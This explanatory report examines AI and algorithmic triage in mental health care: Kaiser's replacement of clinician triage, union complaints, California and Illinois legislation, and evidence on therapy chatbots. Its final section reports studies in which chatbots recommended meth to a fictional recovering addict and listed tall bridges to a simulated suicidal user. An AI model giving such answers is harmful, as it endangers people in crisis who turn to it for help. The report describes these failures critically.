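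The Alliance agreement would have given these nurses little protection. To use the tone-rating tool on Alliance members, Kaiser would have to inform their union. If the tool affected more than one region, the task force could discuss it and recommend changes, and the local union could use whatever bargaining rights it had. Kaiser could still go ahead over the objections of the task force's labor members. The California Nurses Association's own contract already requires notice of new technology, but the union told The Markup that Kaiser sometimes fails to give it. The Coalition, which has its own committee on AI, has made a similar complaint and asks workers to report any AI they notice.

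The nurses raised their concerns in contract talks in the summer of 2026, while Kaiser's therapists pursued a separate dispute over triage. On September 1, nurses picketed across California over staffing and protections from AI (Vinasco, 2026, *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*). The dispute over monitoring was still unresolved a week later (Twenter, 2026, *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times*).

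## Kaiser's therapists and automated triage

About 2,400 psychologists, social workers and other therapists at Kaiser in Northern California are not part of the Alliance's AI agreement. They belong to the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which has raised its objections in bargaining, with regulators and in the state legislature. Its main complaint is that Kaiser took mental health triage away from licensed clinicians and gave it to clerks and an online questionnaire.

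### From clinicians to clerks

The National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) describes Kaiser's old and new triage systems in a July 20 complaint to the U.S. Department of Labor and California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans. Under the old system, a member who phoned for help spoke to a triage clinician, such as a psychologist or clinical social worker. New triage clinicians watched an experienced colleague for four weeks and usually needed about a year to become fully competent.

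In a 10- to 15-minute call, the clinician took a brief history, asked about risk of self-harm or violence, and made a preliminary diagnosis. She then decided whether the caller should go to an emergency room, see someone within 48 hours, or wait up to ten business days for a routine appointment.

In January 2024 Kaiser introduced calls in which telephone service representatives, who generally need only a high school diploma, read out set questions about symptoms and suicidal thoughts. The union says that these calls typically last less than three minutes and that an algorithm uses the answers to choose the next step. If a caller may be in danger or a danger to others, the representative transfers the call to a licensed clinician at a regional center. Otherwise the representative books an urgent or routine appointment, or sends the caller to an outside company or a Kaiser program for mild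 to moderate symptoms. Therapists told the union that no clinician reviews these decisions.

Clinicians therefore still assess callers whose answers suggest immediate danger. The change matters most for people who are at risk but don't admit it to a clerk. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist in Oakland and member of the union's bargaining committee, said that people with depression commonly play down their symptoms, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026).

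The new calls cost less to staff. A clinician handled four to six of the old calls an hour, while a clerk, at a lower wage, could handle 20 of the new ones.

### The e-visit, step by step

Kaiser had opened an online route to care a few months earlier, in late 2023. A member logs in to its website, chooses "E-Visit" and picks a symptom from a list that includes "Acne" and "Anxiety and Depression". The union's complaint includes screenshots of the steps that follow.

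On the first page, Kaiser tells members that the service is only for non-urgent concerns. It tells them to call 911 or go to a hospital in an emergency, and to phone their local mental health clinic if they have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms. The union points out that people with psychosis may not recognize it. Kaiser also warns that treatment decisions depend on members' answers and that inaccurate answers can lead to harm. Members then confirm that they are in Northern California and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist.

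She then answers up to 15 multiple-choice questions about how often particular symptoms have bothered her in the past two weeks, from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Seven are from the GAD-7, a standard questionnaire for anxiety, and eight are from the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question test for depression. Each answer is normally worth zero to three points. The first page has two questions from each test, a combination that clinicians often use as a quick screen. A member who scored very low on those four questions could not continue.

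Kaiser left out the PHQ-9's ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm. Researchers often use the other eight questions alone in surveys and get much the same depression scores as with all nine. But without the ninth, the questionnaire has no question about suicide, so the member has to read the warning on the first page and decide for herself whether it applies to her.

The recommendation appears within seconds. The union gathered results from four e-visits between April 23 and June 8, 2026, each with symptoms of a different severity.

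| Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | What the e-visit offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress-management support, self-care apps or health classes, with the option of contacting a local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

The last row shows the highest possible scores. Someone who reported every symptom nearly every day got two links for booking therapy and no indication of how soon she needed an appointment. A triage clinician would probably have asked such a caller more questions and could have booked her an appointment within 48 hours.

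The members with mild and moderate symptoms got the same offer, Meru Health. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes it as a 12-week program that combines videos and activities in an app with up to four remote sessions with a licensed therapist. The union objects to relying on cut points, the scores that divide one level of severity from the next, because a person who scores 9 for depression may hardly differ from one who scores 10. That cut point, between mild and moderate, seems to have made no difference here. A cut point at some higher score must change the offer, but four results are too few to locate it.

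Kaiser wrote on its website in December 2025 that a health care professional reviews e-visit answers and that members get a reply within four hours. The union responds that nobody could review the answers in a few seconds. Both could be right if a professional reads the answers after the recommendation appears. Kaiser may also have been describing e-visits for other conditions, since it offers e-visits for about 30 conditions. Its spokesperson, Lena Howland, gave CalMatters no further details about the technology.

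### How much of this is AI?

Most of what the union has documented is either work moved to cheaper staff, such as clerks following a script, or a fixed scoring rule. In materials the union has quoted, Kaiser said its intake system uses "built-in logic and algorithm" to identify a caller's level of distress, which could be just a list of if-then rules. The e-visit appears to add up points and match the total to a referral. None of the four results would require software that learns from data.

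Howland said the e-visit "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity". That may be accurate, but a fixed rule can replace a clinician as completely as AI can. The e-visit counts as substitution in this report if nobody reviews its recommendations before patients act on them.

Some therapists do describe the new system as AI. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a Kaiser chronic-pain program, told Romeo that it had become much harder to refer patients with intense depression or delusions for psychiatric care. Some patients never heard from anyone, she said, and others ended up in group classes. She blamed "whatever their filtering system is", which suggests Kaiser's own psychologists don't know how it works. Therapists also complain that Kaiser won't disclose how it uses or shares data from the transcription tools that record their sessions.

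Workers have reported similar problems at Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based provider that uses Limbic's AI intake chatbot. A specialist in Madison said Rogers had assigned the lowest level of care in her building to a patient who was at severe risk of suicide and needed to be in a hospital. Rogers says that only licensed clinicians make admission, placement and treatment decisions. If the workers at both providers are right, the danger may come less from AI than from deciding on care before a clinician has talked to the patient.

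### What the evidence can show

Harimandir Khalsa joined a team of nine at Kaiser's Walnut Creek Medical Center just over three years before Romeo's report, and by August 2026 three triage clinicians were left. She typically takes almost two dozen triage calls a day, up to a third of them from people who have struggled to get appropriate care. She described delays of weeks and cases where the new system had missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. Marcucci-Morris, who typically sees patients about two weeks after triage, said their symptoms had become significantly more severe. The union has collected more than 70 incidents that it presents as failures of the new triage.

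These accounts are good evidence that the system sometimes fails, but they can't show how often. The union says thousands of people a week go through it. Seventy incidents would be a tiny fraction of that, though therapists may hear about only a few of the failures. Khalsa also sees an unrepresentative group of patients, because clerks now handle many simpler requests. Her calls would have become harder even if patients as a whole were doing no worse. A member who booked therapy online in five minutes and was happy with it would also have no reason to speak to her.

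The witnesses have a stake in the contract talks, and NUHW helps fund Capital & Main, which first published Romeo's report and disclosed the connection. The drop from nine clinicians to three is better evidence of lost work than of harm to patients. The figure comes from one medical center, and it is unclear whether the other six lost their jobs, moved to other duties or left.

Neither side appears to have published a controlled comparison of the old and new triage. Kaiser introduced the e-visit and the clerks' calls within months of each other, so it would be hard to separate their effects even if complaints rose sharply. Kaiser could still test the e-visit by having licensed clinicians phone a random sample of users the same day, make their own recommendations without seeing the software's, and then compare the two.

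Kaiser's record gives regulators reason to want such evidence. Since 2023 it has agreed to pay more than $231 million to settle state and federal investigations into access to its behavioral care, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. Most of that comes from a 2023 state settlement over serious delays, which included a $50 million fine and $150 million for improvements.

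In February 2026 Kaiser also agreed to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. The Department of Labor said Kaiser had used patients' answers to questionnaires "to improperly prevent patients from receiving care". Kaiser says that case did not involve AI.

However, the state's case grew out of a jump in complaints in 2021, when licensed clinicians still took the calls, so the settlements aren't evidence that clinician triage worked well. Kaiser has largely blamed a shortage of clinicians. It says it has spent more than $2 billion since 2020 on facilities and provider networks, and that it now consistently meets the state's rules on timely care. A shortage would be a good reason to have therapists treat patients instead of answering phones, if the new triage is accurate.

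### The contract talks

The therapists' contract ended in September 2025. NUHW wants a new contract to provide that AI "is not to replace but to assist" employees in caring for patients. The union says Kaiser has refused. A Kaiser spokesperson did not answer Romeo's question about the wording. The union also says Kaiser proposed making it easier to lay off therapists, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of them.

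The AI clause would matter if Kaiser wanted to use a chatbot for assessments or therapy. But it would probably not bring back the old triage, because clerks are not AI and the e-visit may not be either. The union's opposition to Kaiser's separate proposal to refer more patients to outside contractors may therefore be just as important. Critics of that proposal told San Francisco's Board of Supervisors that Kaiser could send patients to companies that use chatbots. Montefiore's nurses faced a similar problem when their hospital argued that the AI belonged to its vendor.

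On March 18, 2026, the 2,400 therapists struck for a day, and about 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them. The therapists had struck for ten weeks in 2022. A one-day strike costs both sides much less but puts less pressure on Kaiser to change its position.

The union then turned to one of Kaiser's large customers. San Francisco's city government, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025, covering more than 39,000 employees and retirees. Therapists testified before the city's supervisors at a July 21 hearing that Kaiser executives declined to attend. Supervisor Chyanne Chen promised a resolution calling on Kaiser to accept the union's AI wording and drop its proposal on outside referrals.

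San Francisco's Board of Supervisors later adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care, as Gokhale (2026) reported in *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*. The resolution does not bind Kaiser, but officials could raise the issue when they next negotiate premiums.

Kaiser and the union expected to begin mediation in August. By early December, more than a year after the old contract ended, neither appeared to have announced an agreement.

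### The complaints to regulators

NUHW's first complaint to the state about triage, filed in July 2025, concerned the clerks. California law lets unlicensed staff ask a caller questions on behalf of a licensed professional, but forbids them "under any circumstances" to use the answers to assess the caller or decide when the caller needs to see a professional. Kaiser says the clerks make appointments and are trained to pass emergencies to clinical staff. But choosing between an appointment within 48 hours and a routine one means deciding how soon a patient needs care. If the union has described the calls accurately, this looks like its strongest legal claim.

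The law defines triage as an assessment made through communication with a doctor, registered nurse or other qualified professional, so a caller who speaks only to a clerk has not been triaged. Kaiser might argue that the clerk decides nothing because clinicians approved the script in advance, but the caller would still not have communicated with a qualified professional.

The July 2026 complaint adds the e-visit. The union relies partly on a law about health plans' use of an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to decide whether care is medically necessary. Under that law, software may not replace a health care provider's decision or deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the law also covers algorithms and other software tools, the union does not have to prove that the e-visit is AI.

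But the law covers only utilization review and similar decisions about requests for care. The union argues that the e-visit makes such decisions, because members can't get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser. Kaiser could reply that a person filling in a questionnaire hasn't yet requested treatment, so the software hasn't denied her anything. Kaiser stresses that the e-visit is only one way to get care and that every screen shows a phone number for a live person. But if a clerk answers, the patient is in the situation that the first complaint was about.

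The union also calls the e-visit unauthorized practice. State law includes "assessment" in the work of psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and professional counselors. For counselors, it defines assessment to include "selecting, administering, scoring, and interpreting tests". Read literally, this definition could make a depression quiz in an online magazine unlicensed counseling. A regulator would have better grounds to act against software whose score determines which treatment a patient can book. The union sent its claim to agencies that oversee health plans and copied the state attorney general, although licensing boards usually police unauthorized practice.

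The missing question about suicide may be a more immediate problem for Kaiser. In February 2025 the Department of Managed Health Care found that Kaiser had not shown enough oversight to ensure that patients were screened for suicide risk. NUHW says the e-visit repeats that violation. The department's finding was about Kaiser's quality assurance program and did not single out the questionnaire, but Kaiser will have trouble explaining why it removed the only question about suicide.

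Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, agrees with the union that a licensed professional must decide what level of care a patient needs. NUHW wants the department to order Kaiser to stop and to penalize it more heavily because of its past violations. The department told CalMatters in July that it was investigating but had to keep the details confidential. It also said no union had previously complained to it about a health plan's alleged use of algorithms and AI in behavioral care. NUHW has also complained to the NLRB that Kaiser ignored its requests for information about the clerks' work. By early December, neither agency appeared to have announced a ruling.

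### AB 2575 and the right to override

NUHW also backed two bills sponsored by the California Nurses Association. One of them, Assemblymember Liz Ortega's Assembly Bill 2575, would have given workers throughout the state some of the protection that nurses get from an override clause. Under the final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), an employer could not have retaliated against someone giving direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's decision to override, or rely on, AI that supports clinical decisions. A worker could have complained to the state Labor Commissioner, who could have issued a citation and ordered temporary relief during the investigation.

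Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy requiring them to accept the software's output. The word "solely" would have left employers some room to discipline workers who overrode the software. A hospital that disciplined a nurse for ignoring a sepsis alert could have said it was punishing her for the delay in treatment.

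A second part of the bill dealt with lawsuits. Suppose AI recommends the wrong dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient sues the hospital and the software company. Neither could have escaped liability by arguing that the nurse failed to override the AI, though both could still have argued that the nurse was partly at fault. This part would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual clinicians.

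The California Hospital Association, Kaiser and others signed a letter opposing the bill in March. In *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, the association objected that the bill would have barred a hospital from acting against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed". That overstates the final version, which would still have let a hospital discipline a worker whose care fell below the professional standard. The objection is more accurate for cases in which a reasonable override led to harm. The association also argued that the bill would undermine AI's benefits for quality, cost and clinicians' well-being.

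Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Romeo that medicine needs "room for safe experimentation with oversight, as opposed to locking in the status quo". His concern applies more to the bill's earlier version than to its final one. The April version would have required employers to give workers information about AI tools and prohibited AI from replacing professional judgment, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature dropped both provisions. The version it passed would not have stopped any hospital from trying a new tool, though the prospect of lawsuits might have made some more cautious.

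Ortega replied that AI was already saving lives but "can also get it wrong", and that patients and workers needed protection when it did. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* quotes Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labor federation, as saying AB 2575 would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". The bill's final text contained no such protection, and it would have done little for Khalsa's former teammates because they could not override recommendations that never reached them.

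The Assembly gave the bill final approval on August 31, by 51 votes to 16, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions of clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. He did not discuss the part on lawsuits in his veto message.

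The drafters had tried to meet the objection about expertise by providing that the commissioner need not rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. In practice, the commissioner might have found that question hard to avoid. If a hospital said it had fired a nurse for endangering a patient, the commissioner would have had to assess her care to some extent to judge whether that was the real reason. Lawmakers could address this by giving the commissioner clinical advisers or by sending such cases to the licensing boards.

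In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, National Nurses United said the veto gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. Nurses with an override clause in their contracts still have that protection, but most of the state's other clinicians must rely on general employment law.

### AB 1979 and its limits

Newsom signed the second bill, Assemblymember Mia Bonta's Assembly Bill 1979, on the same day. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can use their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to perform on its own any clinical function reserved by law for license holders, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The law also applies medical confidentiality rules to health care chatbots.

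Successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that an earlier version of the bill would have required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on AI output. The final version depends on which functions other laws reserve to license holders. It therefore adds little where scope of practice is vague, but gives licensing boards a clearer basis for action where the scope is well defined. The boards may seek a court order against an organization whose use of AI amounts to unlicensed practice.

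The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses the state's social workers, counselors, and marriage and family therapists, supported the measure, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026). In April, its staff had also recommended supporting AB 2575, according to board records.

Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for that session (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Both of the bills they lost would have protected health care workers. One of the new laws requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff (Governor of California, 2026, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*), but it may not help a triage team that shrinks by a few people at a time.

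Newsom also vetoed Senate Bill 903, which dealt more directly with mental health screening. The bill would have let AI score a questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Nonalgorithmic reports that he thought its restrictions were too broad, including the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited lawmakers to keep working on the issue. The bill would have allowed much more use of AI than Illinois's ban on AI therapy does.

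AB 1979's ban on using AI to direct unlicensed staff seems to closely match Kaiser's use of clerks and an algorithm. But the ban applies only to tools that include AI, which California law generally defines as a system that can "infer" from its input how to generate an output. Kaiser could argue that following a fixed script or adding up 15 answers involves no inference. AB 1979 also lists hospitals, clinics and medical offices but not health plans, so whether it applies may depend on which part of Kaiser runs the triage system.

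Most California bills signed in 2026 take effect on January 1, 2027. If this one does, a licensing board will have to find out what Kaiser's software is before using the law against the company. Until then, the union's older arguments are safer, because the triage law requires a licensed professional whether or not the replacement is AI.

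## Illinois's ban on AI therapy without a licensed professional

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* with no votes against it, and the act took effect on August 1, 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it. It allows only license holders to provide therapy and lists the tasks that they may not leave to AI. A year later, California's governor vetoed less strict limits on AI in mental health screening because he thought they were too broad.

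### Whom the Act covers

Under the main ban, no "individual, corporation, or entity" may provide or advertise therapy to people in Illinois, whether in person or through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban therefore covers an app company in another state that has users in Illinois, as well as an unlicensed person who offers to treat anxiety without any software.

The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. "Improve" is broad enough to cover a meditation app unless an exception applies. Self-help and educational materials are exempt if they are available to the public and do not purport to be therapy. The law also exempts explicitly faith-based counseling by religious leaders and peer support, in which people who have lived with mental illness or addiction offer encouragement and guidance but not clinical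 treatment. A chatbot is neither a religious leader nor a person with such experience, so an app maker would probably have to rely on the self-help exception. Meditation guides such as Calm remain legal, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025).

The Act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counselors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and psychiatric nurses with advanced training, but it expressly excludes physicians. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Travis Gilly of the Real Safety AI Foundation points out that the rules on AI therefore apply to the psychiatric nurse but not the psychiatrist. Read literally, the Act would also bar psychiatrists from conducting therapy, because only a "licensed professional" may do so. A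 court would be unlikely to conclude that lawmakers meant this. More plausibly, doctors remain under their own licensing law and are exempt from the new limits on AI.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces the Act and, after a hearing, can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. An app with thousands of users could owe millions of dollars if every chatbot conversation counted separately, but at most $10,000 if an entire advertising campaign counted as one violation.

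### What a therapist may use AI for

Therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and drafting messages about appointments. They may also use it for what the Act calls supplementary support, which includes preparing therapy notes, finding referrals and analyzing anonymized data on clients' progress. Therapists remain fully responsible for whatever the software produces.

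If the software records or transcribes a session, the therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. The client must agree in writing and can withdraw consent later. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI does not count as consent.

A therapist may not let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients therapeutically
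- generate recommendations or treatment plans without her review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

The Act forbids some uses of AI that would assist a therapist, along with those that would replace her. Her review makes a difference only for recommendations and treatment plans. Software that listened for signs of despair and alerted her would detect an emotional state, so the Act appears to forbid it even if she made every decision herself. She probably could not give a client a chatbot for practicing coping exercises between appointments, because therapeutic communication includes "guidance, therapeutic strategies, or interventions".

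### Three products under the Act

A psychologist can use software that records her sessions and drafts her notes if her clients consent in writing. If the software also proposes a treatment plan, she has to review and approve the plan. If it marks the moments when a client sounded sad, she has a legal problem, even if she ignores the marks.

The consent rule may matter more in practice than it seems. Gilly cites research in which the share of patients who consented to this kind of recording fell from 81.6 percent to 55.3 percent once they knew what the tool was, where the audio went and which companies had a commercial interest. Illinois requires therapists to disclose less, so a smaller share of clients may refuse there.

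A chatbot sold as a therapist is the Act's clearest target. The company selling it could not comply by hiring a psychologist to supervise it, because the Act bars her from letting AI communicate with clients therapeutically. The company could instead change what it claims to sell. Newsday reported in 2025 that Earkick, a mental health app with a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois but changed its website to call the panda a "chatbot for self care" instead of "Your empathetic AI counselor". Earkick's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the Illinois law "very muddy" and said the app was not diagnosing anyone.

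Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked whether companies could comply just by adding disclaimers, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. A disclaimer should not be enough by itself, because the Act bans providing therapy as well as advertising it. But the self-help exception depends on what a product purports to be, which gives companies a reason to drop the word "therapy" without changing the software.

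Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she has slept badly since her divorce, and it comforts her and suggests a breathing exercise. This is probably legal, because the Act counts emotional support as therapeutic communication only in a "clinical or professional setting", and OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant rather than a mental health service. An app that called itself a therapist could not legally have the same conversation. OpenAI's legal position would be weaker if it advertised ChatGPT in Illinois as help for depression.

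### Who wrote the law

Representative Bob Morgan, a Democrat, introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) on January 28, 2025. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) describes the law as a collaboration among the department, legislators and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. Kyle Hillman, the chapter's director of legislative affairs, thanked the department for its "pivotal role in advising" on the law and called the result a win for "public protection and professional integrity". He also lobbied for Nevada's ban.

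The state's announcement of the law lists "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" among its benefits, although the Act's statement of purpose mentions only consumers. The announcement also cites a 2024 legislative hearing at which experts warned against treating AI as "a cheaper alternative to expert medical care".

A professional association helped write a law that keeps out a cheaper substitute, as the self-interest account would predict. But the Act is not purely protectionist, since it lets clergy and peer supporters offer help without a clinical license and restricts therapists' own use of software that might save them time. Therapists had also lost little work to chatbots by the time it passed, so the state was mostly guarding against future losses.

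Supporters publicly defended the ban on grounds of safety and accountability. Morgan objected to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability", according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*. A client harmed by a therapist can sue for malpractice and ask the state to revoke the therapist's license. The Act does little to give harmed chatbot users an equivalent remedy, since the fine goes to the department and the Act creates no right for them to sue.

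### Withdrawals and enforcement

Ash, marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy", blocked new users in Illinois within days of the signing. At first it told them that the state was still working out its policies for such services. It later urged them to email their legislators and complained that "misguided legislation" had left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm".

The department relies on complaints, which it investigates as it does reports about licensed or unlicensed people. Its head, Mario Treto Jr., declined to say how he would treat particular products and promised to follow "the letter of the law". By early December 2026, the department did not appear to have announced a fine under the Act, and no company appeared to have challenged the Act in court. Ash's withdrawal shows that the law can lead to a product's removal without a fine, but Earkick has stayed, which leaves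 the meaning of "therapy" unsettled.

State officials have also used older laws. The Consumer Federation of America complained to attorneys general and licensing boards in every state about therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, where users can talk to chatbots with invented personalities. It said some characters had given fabricated license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. After a lawsuit over a child's suicide, Illinois and other states investigated Character.AI and found potential consumer protection and privacy violations. In October 2026, Illinois and other states asked for safeguards in any sale of the bankrupt company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

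The federal government could still limit what states do. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later Illinois and other states were increasingly doing so (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). In September 2026, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors industry self-regulation (WilmerHale, 2026, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*). A president's warning does not cancel the Illinois Act, but Congress could override it. Doing so would displace a rule about who may practice a health profession, which states have long decided, as well as a rule about AI.

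### What other states chose

*State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app maker, compares the statutes. Four of them show how much the designs differ.

| State | Main prohibitions | Highest fine per violation | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Selling or sharing users' health information or what they type; using it to target ads; failing to disclose that the chatbot is AI | $2,500 | May 2025 |
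| Nevada | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor; offering AI "specifically programmed" for professional mental health care; using AI in direct care | $15,000 | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts; letting AI treat clients or detect emotions | $10,000 | August 2025 |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | July 2026 |

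Whether Nevada's law covers a product depends on what the company says about it and what the company built it to do. The words "specifically programmed" exclude general chatbots more clearly than Illinois's law does. Nevada also bars schools from using AI as a counselor, psychologist or social worker.

Utah lets mental health chatbots operate but requires them to disclose that they are AI before the first use, after a user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defense if the state later accuses it of a violation. It can show ads if it labels them clearly and discloses its business ties to the advertiser, according to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*. These rules protect users from some kinds of deception but do little for someone who knows she is talking to software and gets dangerous advice from it.

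In June 2026 Rhode Island copied Illinois's law almost word for word, and Vermont passed its own version. Tennessee's law covers only advertising, though it appears to let individuals sue. Lists of the bans differ partly because of laws like Tennessee's. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee's law, as well as bans in Colorado and Maine that Moen's survey leaves out.

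State laws differ, so a chatbot could satisfy Utah's disclosure rules and still provide therapy illegally in Illinois (Quartz, 2026). Texas and Pennsylvania have gone after chatbot companies without passing a new law, using decades-old consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules.

California's Assembly Bill 489, which lawmakers passed in 2025, targets false claims to a license. Existing law barred unlicensed people from using titles such as "psychologist". The bill extended those rules to AI and prohibited any wording that implies a licensed person is providing the advice. It covers both how an AI system functions and how it is advertised, so a chatbot that claims a license during a conversation can break the law even if the company's ads are accurate. But AB 489 lets an app counsel someone with depression as long as it doesn't present itself as licensed.

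Senate Bill 903, one of two health care AI bills that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2026, would have brought California's law much closer to Illinois's. *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists among the bill's sponsors, along with the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents Kaiser's therapists. The California Medical Association and the state's hospitals opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, arguing that licensing laws already prohibited therapy by AI and that the bill would restrict software that directs patients to the right care.

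Their argument about existing law would make much of the Illinois ban unnecessary too. The American Psychological Association was less confident in existing law, and in 2024 it told the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, that chatbots might be escaping licensing laws because they are not human. A new statute settles that question, which is useful when neither a company nor a licensing board wants to be the first to test an older law in court.

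Unlike Illinois's law, the version of SB 903 before the committee in July 2026 also exempted research and let a chatbot communicate with therapy clients if the chatbot had FDA approval for that use and met federal privacy rules. The final bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

Other laws regulate "companion" chatbots, which offer conversation and friendship rather than treatment. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California added independent child-safety audits in 2026 and allowed children harmed by a violation, or their parents, to sue. These laws are better suited than the Illinois Act to protecting people who seek comfort from a chatbot that never claims to offer therapy.

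### The case for allowing therapy chatbots

The Act takes away therapy chatbots, a possible source of help, from many people who would not otherwise see a therapist, and it does not train or pay for any additional therapists. In 2024 the federal Health Resources and Services Administration estimated that about 122 million Americans, more than a third of the population, lived in areas with too few mental health professionals. Nearly one-third of Californians live in such areas, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, in which the Office of Senator Steve Padilla supported a ban. The California committee's analysis cites research in which almost half of American adults with mental health needs reported barriers to care, such as cost, stigma and scarcity.

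The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from a trial of Therabot, run by the Dartmouth team that built it. It was the first known randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. The researchers trained Therabot on good therapeutic responses they had written, and the trial included people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They randomly assigned 210 adults, 106 to use the chatbot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

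After eight weeks, the scores of participants with depression had fallen on the 27-point PHQ-9 depression scale by an average of 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points on the waiting list. Kaiser uses most of the PHQ-9's questions in its e-visit. Therabot users with anxiety or eating disorders also improved more than those who waited. Users rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a therapist.

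The waiting list is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise have no therapist, but comparing Therabot with it doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. A person also monitored every Therabot conversation and intervened when a response was harmful or had no basis in evidence. Apps that people download may have no such supervision. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist whose lab leads the research, wants larger studies and says the field should be much more cautious.

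Evidence from earlier chatbots is weaker. In a two-week trial of 70 college students, those who used Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, became less depressed. The trial was too small and short to show whether the benefit would last or extend to people with severe illness. About 1.5 million people had used Woebot's app by the time the company closed it in 2025, after struggling with the FDA's requirements for marketing it and with competition from general chatbots.

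Jacobson mainly objects that Illinois gives developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. The FDA gave the maker of Sedasys, the sedation machine, such a route. The Illinois Act has no exception for research or even for chatbots that the FDA has authorized. A careful developer therefore has less to gain in Illinois than a company that avoids the word "therapy" and does no testing.

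### The harms, and the drafters' reply

Researchers have documented chatbots giving dangerous answers. In a study from the University of California, Berkeley, a chatbot recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. Jared Moore of Stanford and his colleagues tested chatbots with simulated mental health problems. When a simulated user said he had lost his job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters, several chatbots listed bridges. A therapist should notice the possible suicide risk. Both studies date from early 2025, so they don't show how often the models of late 2026 would fail in the same way. Because the users were invented, the studies also didn't measure harm to patients.

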